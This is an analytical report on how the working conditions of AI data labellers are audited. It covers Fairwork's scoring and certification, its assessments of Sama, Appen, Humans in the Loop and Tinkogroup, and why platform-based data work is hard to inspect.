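No data-labelling company can yet earn anything like the FAIRTRADE Mark. For years, some called their own work ethical, and clients had little to check the claim against. Fairwork, a research project that began at Oxford, has assessed at least four of these companies since 2023, and it now offers certificates to the AI developers and other firms that hire them. Its researchers found serious problems, even at companies with a good reputation. The companies made dozens of changes in response, but it is less clear how many of those changes lasted.

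### Companies that called themselves ethical

MIT Technology Review's 2019 article *These companies claim to provide “fair-trade” data work. Do they?* looks at five labelling companies: Alegion, CloudFactory, Digital Divide Data, iMerit and Samasource (later Sama). They called themselves "impact" companies, meaning roughly that they offered better conditions and prospects than the rest of the industry, often to people who struggled to find work.

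No law or strong industry standard defined the term, so each company used its own definition. Alegion, a Texan company, was seven years old but had used the label for only about a year. Sara Enright of the Global Impact Sourcing Coalition, an industry body, doubted that occasional gig work for an hour a day should count, because it didn't lead to a career or out of poverty. Under ISO's definitions, the companies were making first-party claims, which means they were vouching for themselves.

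*Goodbye Tourists, Hello Labelers*, a newsletter article published during the Covid pandemic, suggested a measure for AI similar to the Fair Trade labels on groceries. But companies went on describing themselves as ethical without such a measure. In *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*, Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 116 outsourcing firms that do data work, and 19 of them advertised "impact sourcing" or "ethical outsourcing".

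### What B Corp status checks

Sama was the first data annotation company to become a B Corp, a status that the American non-profit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives labelling work to refugees and people in conflict zones, is also a B Corp.

B Lab certifies a company's overall conduct, including its treatment of workers. Under its older rules, a company answered a long questionnaire about its governance, workers, community, environment and customers, and needed at least 80 points out of 200. B Lab's staff then checked the answers, mainly against documents. A labelling company could offset weak job security with high marks for hiring poor people. In 2025, B Lab published new standards that set minimum requirements in seven areas, including fair work, which should make such offsetting harder.

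The older B Corp status could miss a great deal. Sama held it when Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) concluded, in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, that the company appeared to meet none of their five principles. Sama had publicly committed to paying everyone a living wage, and its impact team calculated the figure each year. But Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues found that the company treated this figure as a guideline, so actual wages could be well below it.

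### Five principles, ten points

Fairwork started in 2018 by rating gig-work platforms, such as delivery apps, and later adapted its method to AI. It scores a company out of 10, with two points for each principle, and a company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. The table summarises the current standard, which Fairwork has extended to cover online platforms as well as outsourcing firms.

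| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the local minimum wage for all hours worked, on time and in full | At least a local living wage |
| Conditions | Protection from risks such as overwork and traumatic material | Paid leave and help with health care for employees; steps towards social protection for the self-employed |
| Contracts | Clear terms that don't stop workers from reporting dangers or organising | The option of a permanent contract after three years of short-term employment; severance pay when the company cuts jobs |
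| Management | No bullying or harassment, and a fair way to appeal against dismissal | Limits on monitoring, and a say for workers in how the company sets targets |
| Representation | A channel for collective complaints and a written promise to bargain with an independent body of workers | A recognised union or similar body, a share in running the company, or formal talks about representation where no such body has asked for recognition |

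The pay rules suit data work unusually well. When working out hourly pay, companies must count time spent waiting for tasks, in compulsory training and in wellbeing sessions, and subtract workers' costs, such as internet access and equipment. For piecework, they must base the rate on an estimate of how long a task takes. If the living wage is $3 an hour and a task takes four minutes, the rate must be at least 20 cents. Companies can't make workers redo a task without pay unless the original was clearly incomplete or fraudulent.

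Fairwork developed the AI principles by interviewing 21 people, holding a focus group and surveying 117 others, including companies, trade unions and governments. Cant and colleagues amended the principles after fieldwork at Amazon in Britain and at Sama, and used the amended version to score Sama. The changes probably made them more relevant to annotators, but the researchers were still adjusting the standard when they applied it, whereas ISO says that requirements should exist before an audit begins.

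None of Fairwork's ten points for AI companies is specifically about child or forced labour. Heeks (2021), in *Fairwork vis-à-vis ILO Decent Work Standards*, describes Fairwork's earlier principles for platforms as a simplified version of the International Labour Organization's list of what makes work decent. Those principles also left out child and forced labour, because there was no evidence of either on the platforms. The omission may be reasonable for an office in Nairobi, but a standard for coltan mines would need to cover both.

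### What the certificate covers

Fairwork scores outsourcing firms but certifies lead firms, the companies that commission the work. This is sensible because a lead firm's decisions can end annotators' jobs, as Meta's did at Sama. According to Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI*, its assessors examine how the lead firm buys and oversees data work, as well as conditions at its suppliers.

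They use three kinds of evidence, and no decision may rest on just one of them:

- **Desk research** on local law, regulations and wages.
- **Management evidence**, including contracts, payroll and complaint records, and interviews with managers at the lead firm and its suppliers.
- **Worker evidence**, from people who take part voluntarily and anonymously. The companies must agree not to retaliate.

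An assessor who can see the client's contracts and the supplier's payroll could compare what the client pays with what workers receive, as Perrigo did for OpenAI and Sama. Few factory auditors can make this comparison.

Fairwork has two levels of certificate. Fairwork Onboard lasts 12 months and confirms that assessors have examined the work and that the lead firm accepts their findings and has agreed to a binding corrective action plan. Fairwork Endorsed confirms that the firm has carried out the plan and remedied the harm. It remains valid as long as conditions keep improving.

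A buyer could easily misread the first level, Onboard. A lead firm could hold it while a supplier underpays annotators, provided the firm had accepted that finding and agreed to a plan to fix it. FLOCERT is stricter, since a new plantation can't start selling Fairtrade bananas until it has fixed every breach of a major criterion.

The certificate normally applies to a defined project, not to everything the lead firm buys. A developer with ten labelling contracts could apply for certification only for the one with its best supplier, and the certificate could be accurate even though nobody had examined the other nine. Fairwork requires every use of its mark to state the scope and can reject a project too narrow to assess credibly, but the developer still proposes which project is assessed.

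Computing infrastructure, model development and specialised engineering are typically outside the scope because, Fairwork explains, they involve different kinds of employment, risk and access. A certificate for an AI product would therefore normally cover the people who labelled its data, but not those who assembled its servers or mined the tantalum in them.

The process can take longer than many labelling projects last. By Fairwork's estimates, the stages up to the corrective action plan take 23 to 40 weeks in total. According to Fairwork's *Certification Pathways*, the follow-up assessment usually comes 12 to 24 months after the firm starts making changes. If the project ends before then, the workers who gave evidence might leave before anyone checks whether the plan helped them.

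### Who pays, and what stays private

The lead firm pays for the assessment, and Fairwork sets the price according to the number of suppliers, their locations and the depth of the assessment. Fairwork is a non-profit and says it has no commercial stake in the outcome, but it needs lead firms to buy its assessments. As with FLOCERT, a lead firm can't choose a more lenient auditor, though it can go without the certificate.

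Fairwork also designs improvement plans with its clients, trains their staff and suppliers, and later decides whether the plans have worked. Its involvement could help workers, because Fairwork knows much more about labelling than most procurement departments do. But assessors may find it awkward to report that their own organisation's advice has failed. FLOCERT avoids this problem by leaving plantations to propose their own corrective measures.

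A lead firm can buy an audit without seeking certification, and the results stay confidential unless it chooses to publish them. If the firm is certified, Fairwork publishes a report "where publication is agreed", and the certification mark then links to it. The public could apparently see the level, scope and dates of a firm's certificate but not what the assessors found.

Fairwork's descriptions of the scheme don't fully agree. *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*, on Oxford University's website, says firms receive Onboard recognition for an audit alone, while the certification body's site says it is only for firms that commit to the full process. The Oxford site also says assessors examine a firm's full AI supply chain, not one project. Until Fairwork settles this, a buyer who sees an Onboard badge would have to ask what it covers.

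As of December 2026, no AI developer seems to have publicly won a certificate. Fairwork had launched the scheme by 2025, but its website named no certified lead firm in late November 2026. The site's two case studies cover Sama and Humans in the Loop, suppliers that have scores but not certificates. It also lists McDonald's Germany as a partner that signed the Fairwork Pledge, a separate promise for organisations that want to support fairer digital work. Some lead firm may have been going through the certification process without announcing it.

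### Sama's first assessment

The best evidence on Fairwork's method comes from its assessments of Sama, the only company in this group that it has assessed twice. Sama asked for the first assessment in early 2023, around the time Perrigo reported on its work for OpenAI. The research was part of a project of the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative supported by 29 countries. Sama didn't pay for it and had no veto over the findings.

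The researchers spent two weeks in East Africa and visited three of Sama's four delivery centres, two in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda. They conducted 46 interviews. Sama invited some of the workers, and the researchers found others through personal contacts, without the company's knowledge. On one production floor, a worker said that the managers usually shouted but weren't doing so because the researchers were there.

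Workers described unpaid overtime, bullying, sexual harassment and intrusive screen monitoring. One said they worked 60 hours a week or more, although Kenyan law sets a limit of 58. Many had contracts of one or three months, some renewed for years. When a contract ended, a worker could be "on the bench", waiting without pay for another. Some women said they had lost their jobs shortly before they were due to give birth and so did not get their maternity leave.

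A 28-year-old annotator in Gulu had worked seven days a week for over a year, and her daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800. She suffered back pain and blackouts. She told the researchers that she had received no overtime pay for three months and had taken out loans.

Fairwork gave Sama these findings in August 2023. Senior managers said they hadn't known that one-month contracts were so common. Sama made or promised 24 changes, including a living wage for everyone from September, a limit on working hours and contracts of at least a year for most people on long projects. Cant and colleagues estimated that about 4,000 workers would get a pay rise of up to 15%.

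Sama's published score in December was 5 out of 10, with two points for pay, two for conditions and one for contracts. The researchers gave no points for management because they wanted to see whether the new policies worked first. They were less cautious about conditions, awarding both points largely for new policies on stress, illness and maternity. Those policies were at most a few months old, so it was too early to know whether line managers would follow them.

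### Two years later

In 2024 Fairwork invited Sama to take part in a follow-up. Sama agreed but refused to let the researchers visit its sites or send a survey to all its workers. The researchers instead recruited 32 current and recent workers through unions, worker organisations, academics and social media. Fairwork (2025) gave Sama 3 out of 10, with one point each for pay, conditions and contracts.

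Sama made 24 promises in 2023, and Fairwork couldn't confirm that it had kept seven of them. For instance, Sama still hadn't made one-year contracts the default. Contracts now lasted as long as the project a worker was assigned to, which was better than a string of one-month contracts. But one annotator had hers renewed every six months. Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, however long they had worked there, and paid no severance when it didn't renew a fixed-term one.

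Sama lost the point for a living wage because it left dependants out of the cost of food when calculating the figure. It said it had used the Anker method, a common way of estimating what a family needs. In a hypothetical family of two working parents and two children, food costs $60 a month for each person and everything else costs the family $240. Leaving out the children's food would lower the family's estimated monthly costs from $480 to $360.

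| | Counting everyone's food | Leaving out the children's food |
|---|---|---|
| Food | $240 | $120 |
| Everything else | $240 | $240 |
| Family's total costs | $480 | $360 |
| Living wage for each parent | $240 | $180 |

Both figures could appear in a company report as a living wage, but parents earning the second couldn't feed their children. Fairwork had given Sama this point in 2023 for promising to pay a wage based on the same method. Either Fairwork hadn't looked closely enough at the food costs then, or Sama had changed its formula since. An auditor therefore needs to see how a living wage was calculated, as well as the payslips.

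During the second assessment, Sama made or promised 22 more changes. It raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3%, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238), and its lowest salaries in Kampala and Gulu by 4.7% and 3.8%. Other changes cost little but could matter a lot to some workers. Sama exempted new mothers from night shifts for at least five months after they returned to work, and deleted a contract clause that allowed extra hours without extra pay.

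Workers said that some compulsory activities, such as meetings, wellness sessions and correcting tasks, could still go unpaid. Sama then rewrote its overtime policy to count them, and Fairwork awarded it the minimum-wage point on that basis. The newly rewritten policy only technically met Fairwork's own rule, which was that this time it would give points only for existing policies and practices, or for promises that had led to real improvements.

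Sama also adopted a freedom of association policy, promising not to interfere with unions or collective bargaining. Workers still feared losing their jobs if they complained. One said that when people brought up pay or hours, managers told them they could quit. In 2023, Sama had argued that Kenyan and Ugandan law limited what an employer could say about unions, but that doesn't explain why workers would be afraid to mention their hours.

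The fall from 5 to 3 doesn't necessarily mean conditions got worse. Fairwork had become stricter about promises, and the second group of workers may have been unhappier than the first because unions and worker organisations helped recruit them. Sama could have reduced that bias by allowing a survey of all staff.

Fairwork was right to worry about job security. It published the score in December 2025, four months before Sama announced redundancies after losing Meta's business. Severance pay would have helped workers whose contracts ran out, though no score could have kept Meta as a client.

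### Appen, Humans in the Loop and Tinkogroup

The three other companies differ from Sama in size and in how they engage workers. The table shows what Fairwork could examine at each one.

| Company and year of report | Workers covered | Access | Worker evidence | Score out of 10 | Changes made or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, 2023 | 2,000–4,000 | Three site visits | 46 interviews, including with managers | 0, then 5 | 24 |
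| Sama, 2025 | About 3,300 | No site visit or company-wide survey | 32 workers | 3 | 22 |
| Appen, 2025 | About 1,400 | One site visit and a company-wide survey | 129 survey replies, 14 interviews | 4 | 15 |
| Humans in the Loop, 2025 | About 125 in an average quarter | Online survey through the company and its partners | 19 survey replies, 6 interviews | 6 | 14 |
| Tinkogroup, 2026 | About 55 | Online survey through the company | 23 survey replies, 8 interviews | Not disclosed | 15 |

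Appen, whose clients have included Amazon and Nvidia, claims a "global crowd" of more than a million people. Fairwork (2025) assessed only Appen's office in Imus, near Manila, so the score does not cover the freelancers who make up nearly all of that crowd.

Workers in Imus earned about $278 a month, above the legal minimum, but 57% of survey respondents said they worried about covering their living costs most of the time or always. Appen put workers on unpaid "mandatory time off" when a client had no work for them. Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week, but one annotator said it had sometimes lasted months. Some projects measured "tool time", which stopped counting after two minutes without activity. The same annotator had asked colleagues to click her mouse while she went to the toilet.

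During the assessment, Appen stopped using screen-monitoring software, gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year, and removed trade union membership from the list of data it might collect about workers. It also set up a monthly forum with elected leaders, which earned it a point for representation.

The living wage point depended on how to apply an estimate of a family's needs published by the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group. Appen argued that the figure should apply to the whole family, but IBON advised applying it to each worker, since nobody could estimate how many earners each family had. Appen's objection had some merit, because the usual method divides a family's costs by its number of earners. Fairwork had judged Sama's formula too lenient, and the one it applied to Appen may have been too strict, so the scores for pay are not fully comparable.

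Humans in the Loop scored highest and had the most complicated arrangement. It contracts freelancers in Bulgaria directly and reaches others, mostly in Syria, through charities and small companies. It had promised everyone at least €4 an hour, but some workers received much less after their local partner deducted tax, bank charges and currency fees. The company began asking at least a tenth of its workers each quarter how much they had received. The first check found that people in some places could be losing up to 40% of their pay.

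An auditor who read only the company's payment records would have missed this. Humans in the Loop then raised the minimum to €5 an hour and told partners to take no more than 10% for bank and similar fees. At that rate, a 40% deduction would leave €3 and a 10% deduction €4.50. Alyanak and colleagues treated these changes as essential to the two points for pay. But the company put the limit into its contracts in March 2025 and the research ended in May, so the researchers had little time to check whether partners in a war zone were complying. They also couldn't recruit workers from every partner.

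These freelancers had no paid leave and no guarantee of further work. Sama's annotators on fixed-term contracts had annual, sick and maternity leave and private health insurance, yet Sama scored 3 and Humans in the Loop scored 6. The total score gives equal weight to very different things, so someone choosing between two jobs would learn more from the ten separate points.

Tinkogroup is a small Estonian company whose contractors work from home, mainly in Ukraine. According to Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), they earned about $387 a month on average, nearly twice the minimum wage but less than a living wage. They had no paid leave, and new workers had only a verbal agreement for their first two months. During the assessment, the company adopted policies on harassment, personal data and distressing material, including a right to refuse high-risk tasks. It also edited one document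 to remove a clause allowing dismissal "for any reason", but left the clause in another.

Fairwork didn't publish Tinkogroup's score, although its report on the company says that Fairwork makes scores public to create accountability. The report's recommendations cover six of the ten points, which suggests a score of about 4, but a client shouldn't have to work this out.

### What a few interviews can detect

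Fairwork uses interviews to learn how the work is organised and whether managers follow their own policies, and it doesn't try to interview a representative sample. The interviews are therefore good evidence that a practice exists, but they don't reliably show how many people it affects.

Small samples can still reveal common problems. Suppose a share *q* of workers have experienced some form of abuse and would mention it if interviewed. If assessors interview *n* workers chosen at random, the chance of hearing about it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 32 interviews, as at Sama in 2025, this is 97% if the abuse affects one worker in ten, but only 28% if it affects one in a hundred. With six interviews, as at Humans in the Loop, the chance is 47% even if it affects one in ten.

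Real interviews are less predictable. Frightened workers keep quiet, which lowers the chance of hearing about abuse, but researchers who recruit through unions may be more likely to meet people with complaints. Larger surveys are better at finding rarer problems. On the same optimistic assumptions, the 129 replies from Appen would have given a 73% chance of finding a problem that affected one worker in a hundred.

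Fairwork's approach is better in some ways than the factory audits that Human Rights Watch investigated. Fairwork's researchers found some of Sama's workers without the company's help, and they now usually pay participants more than a local living wage for their time. They heard about sexual harassment at Sama, which auditors often miss. Outside reviewers also score the evidence independently before Fairwork settles on a result. But those reviewers rely on the first team's evidence and don't check it with new interviews, so they can catch a score that is too generous but can't find facts the first team missed.

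The researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each account. Appen got both points for management even though one worker said he had seen people lose their jobs after they complained. That decision was defensible, because several others described their managers as supportive and Appen had shown Fairwork an appeals process. But fear of speaking up was one of the main reasons Sama got no points for management. A company can't easily predict whether it will pass when so much depends on how assessors weigh conflicting testimony.

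### What the assessments changed

Some of the improvements are easy to verify. Sama raised its salary floors, stopped monitoring screens and replaced many one-month contracts with project-length ones. Appen also dropped its monitoring software. Based on Fairwork's follow-up, Sama appears to have kept 17 of its 24 promises from 2023, a respectable record for voluntary changes.

It is harder to say how much of this happened because of Fairwork, since nobody compared these companies with similar ones it hadn't assessed. Humans in the Loop had already intended to raise its minimum pay, and Sama was under heavy pressure from journalists when it asked for its first assessment. Still, it seems unlikely that Sama would have reviewed its one-month contracts so quickly if the researchers hadn't told senior managers about them.

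Many of the other changes are new policies, which are much easier to produce than better conditions. Almost all of Tinkogroup's 15 changes are rewritten documents. A written right to refuse distressing tasks can protect a contractor only if she can turn one down without losing later work. Fairwork says on its website that it has improved conditions for more than 16 million workers, and notes that such figures are "illustrative". They cover all its work, including its ratings of gig platforms, so they are a poor guide to how many annotators are better off.

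### When a company refuses access

Fairwork scored Sama in 2025 without visiting its sites, but the current rules prohibit certification if a supplier denies access or anyone obstructs Fairwork's contact with workers. Under these rules, a lead firm could not have obtained a certificate covering Sama's work in 2025, regardless of Sama's policies.

The rule on access makes a certificate more trustworthy, because a supplier that wants to hide poor conditions can't earn its client a certificate by sending documents and keeping researchers out. The rule does less to inform the public. When Sama kept the researchers away, they found 32 workers by other means and still published a score of 3. If a supplier keeps them away during a certification, the lead firm gets no certificate, and if the audit is confidential, clients and workers may never learn that it was attempted.

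## What makes data work harder or easier to inspect than a farm?

When Sama kept Fairwork's researchers out, they could still find some of its workers, partly because Sama's location was well known in Nairobi. Koebler notes that anyone leaving the airport drives past its business park. Many other data workers label images at home for an online platform, and an auditor who wanted to see their workplace wouldn't know where to go.

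How hard data work is to inspect therefore depends on how a company organises it. An outsourcing firm like Sama employs people, who usually work in an office. A platform like Scale AI's Outlier or Remotasks pays self-employed people by the task, and they log in from home. The table compares both with the banana plantation in Nicaragua.

| What an audit needs | Banana plantation | Outsourcing firm's office | Platform with workers at home |
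|---|---|---|---|
| A place to visit | Fields and packing station | Office | None |
| A known workforce | Payroll | Payroll, but some contracts last only days | Accounts, which other people may be using |
| A product that can be followed | Codes on every box | Digital files, if the client admits to buying them | Digital files, for a client the worker often can't name |
| A stable supplier | Can sell to another buyer | May depend on one or two clients | Can leave a country within days |
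| A worker free to talk | May fear the manager | May fear the manager and a confidentiality agreement | May fear the agreement and losing the account |
| Records of time and pay | Often on paper | Digital, partly in the client's hands | Digital, for every task |

Data work is harder to inspect in most of these ways, but its records could make pay much easier to check.

### When the client leaves

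An auditor would have found Sama's night shift easily. *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes the routine of Grace (a pseudonym), who worked on Meta's AI products. She checked in at 10 p.m. with a biometric scan, switched on the attendance software and logged off at 6 a.m. Meta's own system also recorded her output and bathroom breaks.

Grace said Meta had cleared all the work queues by about midnight on the day the Swedish report on its glasses came out in February 2026. An auditor who came the next morning could have found an office full of workers with no tasks to do.

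A plantation that loses a buyer still has bananas to sell, but an outsourcing firm labels data to order and has nothing to sell until it wins another contract. Silva found in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that a single client sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of such a firm's revenue. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, saying it wanted to be more efficient. American workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour a year earlier, and an audit that praised the raise would have been out of date within months.

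Turnover is also high at firms that keep their clients. Some Kenyan contracts last a month, a week or a few days, according to CBS News.

### Clients and employers that workers can't name

In principle, labelled data is far easier to trace than coltan. A platform can store the annotator's account number and the time with every label, and it doesn't have to mix its files with anyone else's. The obstacle is that companies keep their suppliers secret. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used. Silva used public documents to link Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 suppliers of data work, 18 of which apparently worked for Amazon.

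Workers often know even less. They may see a project's name and instructions but not who ordered it. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that Kenyans who labelled data for Remotasks didn't know it belonged to Scale AI. Some Kenyans who label videos for Chinese AI companies don't know who employs them. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* describes middlemen who recruit through online forms, manage people in WhatsApp groups and pay by mobile phone, with no written contract. An auditor who started from the AI company's list of suppliers might never find these workers.

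Subcontracting causes similar problems in the United States. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies Google with raters, who judge the quality of search results and AI answers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the research and advocacy group TechEquity, says that GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others from at least seven staffing firms. The Nation (2025) reported that raters from staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their co-workers after the agencies took their cut. An auditor who read only GlobalLogic's payroll would miss the lowest-paid raters, and comparing everyone on the project would require at least eight payrolls, one from GlobalLogic and one from each staffing firm.

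### Agreements not to talk

Like farm workers, data workers may keep quiet because they fear their managers, but many have also signed non-disclosure agreements. Clients have legitimate reasons to want these agreements, since a labeller may see an unreleased product or a stranger's private photographs. But workers often think the agreements also forbid them to discuss their own working conditions. FES's *Data Workers' Inquiry* reports that a woman who reviewed graphic content felt unable to describe her job even to her psychotherapist, and said she worked for a call centre.

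The human rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in four countries for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025) report in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* that 75 of the 105 workers approached for the study in Colombia refused to talk, as did 68 of the 110 in Kenya. Together that is two-thirds. Union leaders and organisers blamed non-disclosure agreements, which is plausible, though the workers might have had other reasons, such as having no time or not trusting a stranger.

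An auditor who got the same response rate would hear from only a third of workers, those who were least afraid or had already left. Their accounts could make conditions look better or worse than they were, and the auditor couldn't tell which.

The confidentiality agreement is an unusually easy obstacle to remove. It mainly protects the client, so the client can release workers from it in writing for anything they tell an auditor about pay, hours, safety or treatment. Fairwork's rule protecting workers who report dangers or organise would be stronger if it also named discussions of pay and conversations with assessors. Workers' freedom to discuss pay is already in dispute. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a complaint in which a union accused Hitachi of barring Google's contract staff from discussing their wages and firing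 one who did.

Some current screening tends to make data work harder to inspect. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends labelling companies to its customers, and Silva found that Amazon checks the companies' cybersecurity and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no sign that it checks their labour conditions.

### How Remotasks left Kenya

Mophat Okinyi worked for Remotasks in Nairobi and later collected testimonies from other Remotasks workers for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own industry. In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) reports that the trouble began in December 2023, when AirTM, the company Remotasks used to pay workers, said it was investigating their Remotasks earnings. Workers couldn't withdraw the money. AirTM later told them it was freezing their accounts because the money had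 been improperly obtained, and the funds went back to Remotasks.

In March 2024, Remotasks emailed users that it was ending operations in their location from 8 March. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) reports that the email gave no specific reason but promised payment for completed work. Okinyi says thousands of workers in African countries lost their accounts. One man he interviewed couldn't pay his rent and moved in with a friend, and another had a sick child and no money for the medical bills. Remotasks also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan, according to the journalist Jon Gold.

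Okinyi's handful of interviews can't show how many people lost money or how much they lost. An auditor could have worked that out by comparing completed tasks with payments received, but would have needed Scale AI's and AirTM's records. Remotasks left behind only an error page, whereas a plantation that closed would leave land, a packing station and probably a manager.

Individual workers can lose their accounts just as suddenly. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* reports that at least dozens of people were locked out of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for small online tasks, and that some couldn't access money they had earned. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of workers said an employer or platform had suspended them, and 88% of those got no pay while suspended. An auditor who interviewed only people with working accounts would miss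 many of the workers with the most serious complaints.

### Whose account is it?

The company running a platform may not know who is using its accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as people who wanted to rent, buy or sell accounts on Outlier, which pays workers more in rich countries than in poor ones. One Kenyan contact asked for a Spanish resident's phone number and photo ID. He planned to open the account through a residential proxy, which would make his connection appear to come from a private home in Spain.

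The reporters also advertised for someone to do the work on an account in return for 40% of the earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the offer with them. One said the Canadian owner of his current account let him keep half.

Suppose an Outlier account owned by someone in Italy earns $35 an hour, and a Kenyan woman does the work for 40% of that. She gets $14 and the owner gets $21. Outlier's records would show the owner earning $35 and would not include her. If an auditor called the owner, he would probably report good conditions.

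Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that everyone must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. One man said it had blocked 40 of his. Nobody knows what share of accounts are rented, and the reporters dealt only with people already looking for rental deals. They suggest that many of these people were Kenyan because Remotasks had once employed so many workers in Kenya. If so, some Kenyans kept working for Scale AI after Remotasks left the country, but through accounts in other people's names, where an auditor has little chance of finding them.

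Because accounts are bought and sold, AirTM may have been right in 2023 that some Remotasks earnings came from fraudulent accounts, but honest workers had no good way to show that their own earnings were legitimate.

Some people with genuine accounts have no work to inspect. GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* reports that 5,770 postings by Mindrift, a platform that recruits "AI tutors", advertised only 144 distinct jobs. Most of the workers its two journalists spoke to had waited months for their first task. An auditor who looked only at paid tasks would miss these people.

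### What workers found when they asked each other

Outsiders struggle to reach data workers, so some of the most useful figures come from workers' own organisations. The Data Labelers Association, founded in Nairobi in early 2025, had 800 members that October, according to AFP (2025), and 1,100 by June 2026. It helped run the Kenyan survey in the table. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports the survey's first results.

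| | AWU-CWA and TechEquity, United States | Data Labelers Association and WageIndicator, Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| When | April–July 2025 | During the layoffs at Sama in 2026 |
| Sample | 160 survey replies and 15 interviews | 57 survey replies |
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week | Average of about $170 a month for women and $200 for men, from their main employer or platform |
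| Unpaid time | 66% waited at least three hours a week for tasks; only 30% of respondents got paid for waiting | Women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month |
| Hardship | 25% relied on public assistance | No women and about two in ten men earned enough to cover living and work costs |

Neither sample is random. The Americans answered posts on social media or heard about the survey from other workers, and the Kenyans answered while colleagues were losing their jobs. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But an auditor could use these surveys to decide what to look for, and both suggest starting with unpaid time.

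At the American medians, a worker earns $435 a week, or $15 an hour. If she also spends eight unpaid hours waiting each week, her pay falls to $11.76 an hour. Only 22 people in the survey had ever worked out their pay with waiting time included, and 73% of them believed they had at some point earned less than the minimum wage.

In Kenya, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Those figures are adjusted for working hours, but self-employed labellers also pay for their own internet, electricity and insurance. An auditor who checked only for the minimum wage would have passed nearly all the women, even though none of them could cover their costs.

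### Two dollars or $1.14?

On a farm, an auditor compares a sample of payslips with timesheets that a supervisor may have filled in by hand. A data-labelling platform has to record every task to pay its workers, and a fairly simple program could use those records to calculate every worker's hourly pay.

Checking complete records would be a big improvement on sampling. Fairwork's 32 interviews at Sama would probably have missed a problem that affected one worker in a hundred. If the problem was low pay, checking complete records for all 3,300 Sama workers could find all 33 people affected.

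False records would also be harder to keep in data work than on a farm, where a manager with two sets of books has to fool only the auditor. Sama logged its workers' attendance while Meta logged their activity, so an auditor with both logs could have spotted missing hours by comparing them.

However, the answer depends on which hours the program counts. Suppose a labeller earns $4 for two hours of logged tasks. She also spends an unpaid hour searching for those tasks and an unpaid half hour redoing one that the client rejected.

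| Time counted | Total hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Logged tasks | 2 | $2.00 |
| Logged tasks and searching | 3 | $1.33 |
| Logged tasks, searching and rework | 3.5 | $1.14 |

If the minimum wage were $1.50 an hour, a platform could report paying a third more than the minimum, while a labeller earned about a quarter less than the minimum once waiting time was included. Fairwork also counts qualification tests and the steps needed to get tasks on a platform as working time.

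Logged time can be wrong too. A rater at the outsourcing firm Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that if he took ten minutes to review a video with a five-minute limit, he got paid for five. A former Outlier worker said some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. If the platform keeps only the approved time, or deletes expired tasks, its records will make pay look better than it was. An auditor would therefore need the raw records of when workers opened and closed each task, and should ask a sample of workers whether those times look right.

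Time spent searching for work is the hardest part to measure. Many Kenyan labellers use several platforms, and one may spend an hour waiting for tasks on three at once. Separate audits of the three platforms would count that hour three times. An auditor could divide the hour between the platforms, but would need records from companies that compete with one another.

### Who has the records, and what they reveal

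No single company holds everything an auditor would need.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Times for every task, including rejected and expired ones | Platform, or the client if workers use its software | Working time and rework |
| Logins and searches for tasks | Platform | Waiting and searching |
| Office attendance | Outsourcing firm | Unpaid overtime |
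| Payments, fees and deductions | Employer, staffing agency or payment company | What the worker actually received |
| Invoices and contracts | Client and supplier | How much of the client's money reached workers |
| Suspensions and unpaid balances | Platform | Whether people lost money they had earned |

Companies have been reluctant to share such records even with the workers concerned. For *Data4Mods*, the Swiss non-profit PersonalData.IO and the African Content Moderators Union helped workers in Kenya and Nigeria request their own data from employers such as Sama and Teleperformance. The companies often ignored the requests, answered late or sent incomplete data. A certifier would have more leverage if the client's contract required suppliers to hand over the records before bidding for work.

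The most convincing evidence of working time is also the most intrusive. To prove that a woman at home was waiting for tasks rather than cooking dinner, a platform could film her or record every keystroke. Ephantus Kanyugi, now vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, had to keep a camera on while he worked. In WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, he says he has no idea whether the company stored the images. An audit that rewarded platforms for such evidence would worsen working conditions by encouraging surveillance.

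Fairwork bans continuous webcam monitoring and persistent keystroke tracking unless they are strictly necessary and proportionate. An auditor could check pay without either, using start times, end times and payments, with a random number in place of each worker's name, and would never need to see the images a worker labelled. This would make the estimate of waiting time rougher, but still better than counting waiting time as zero.

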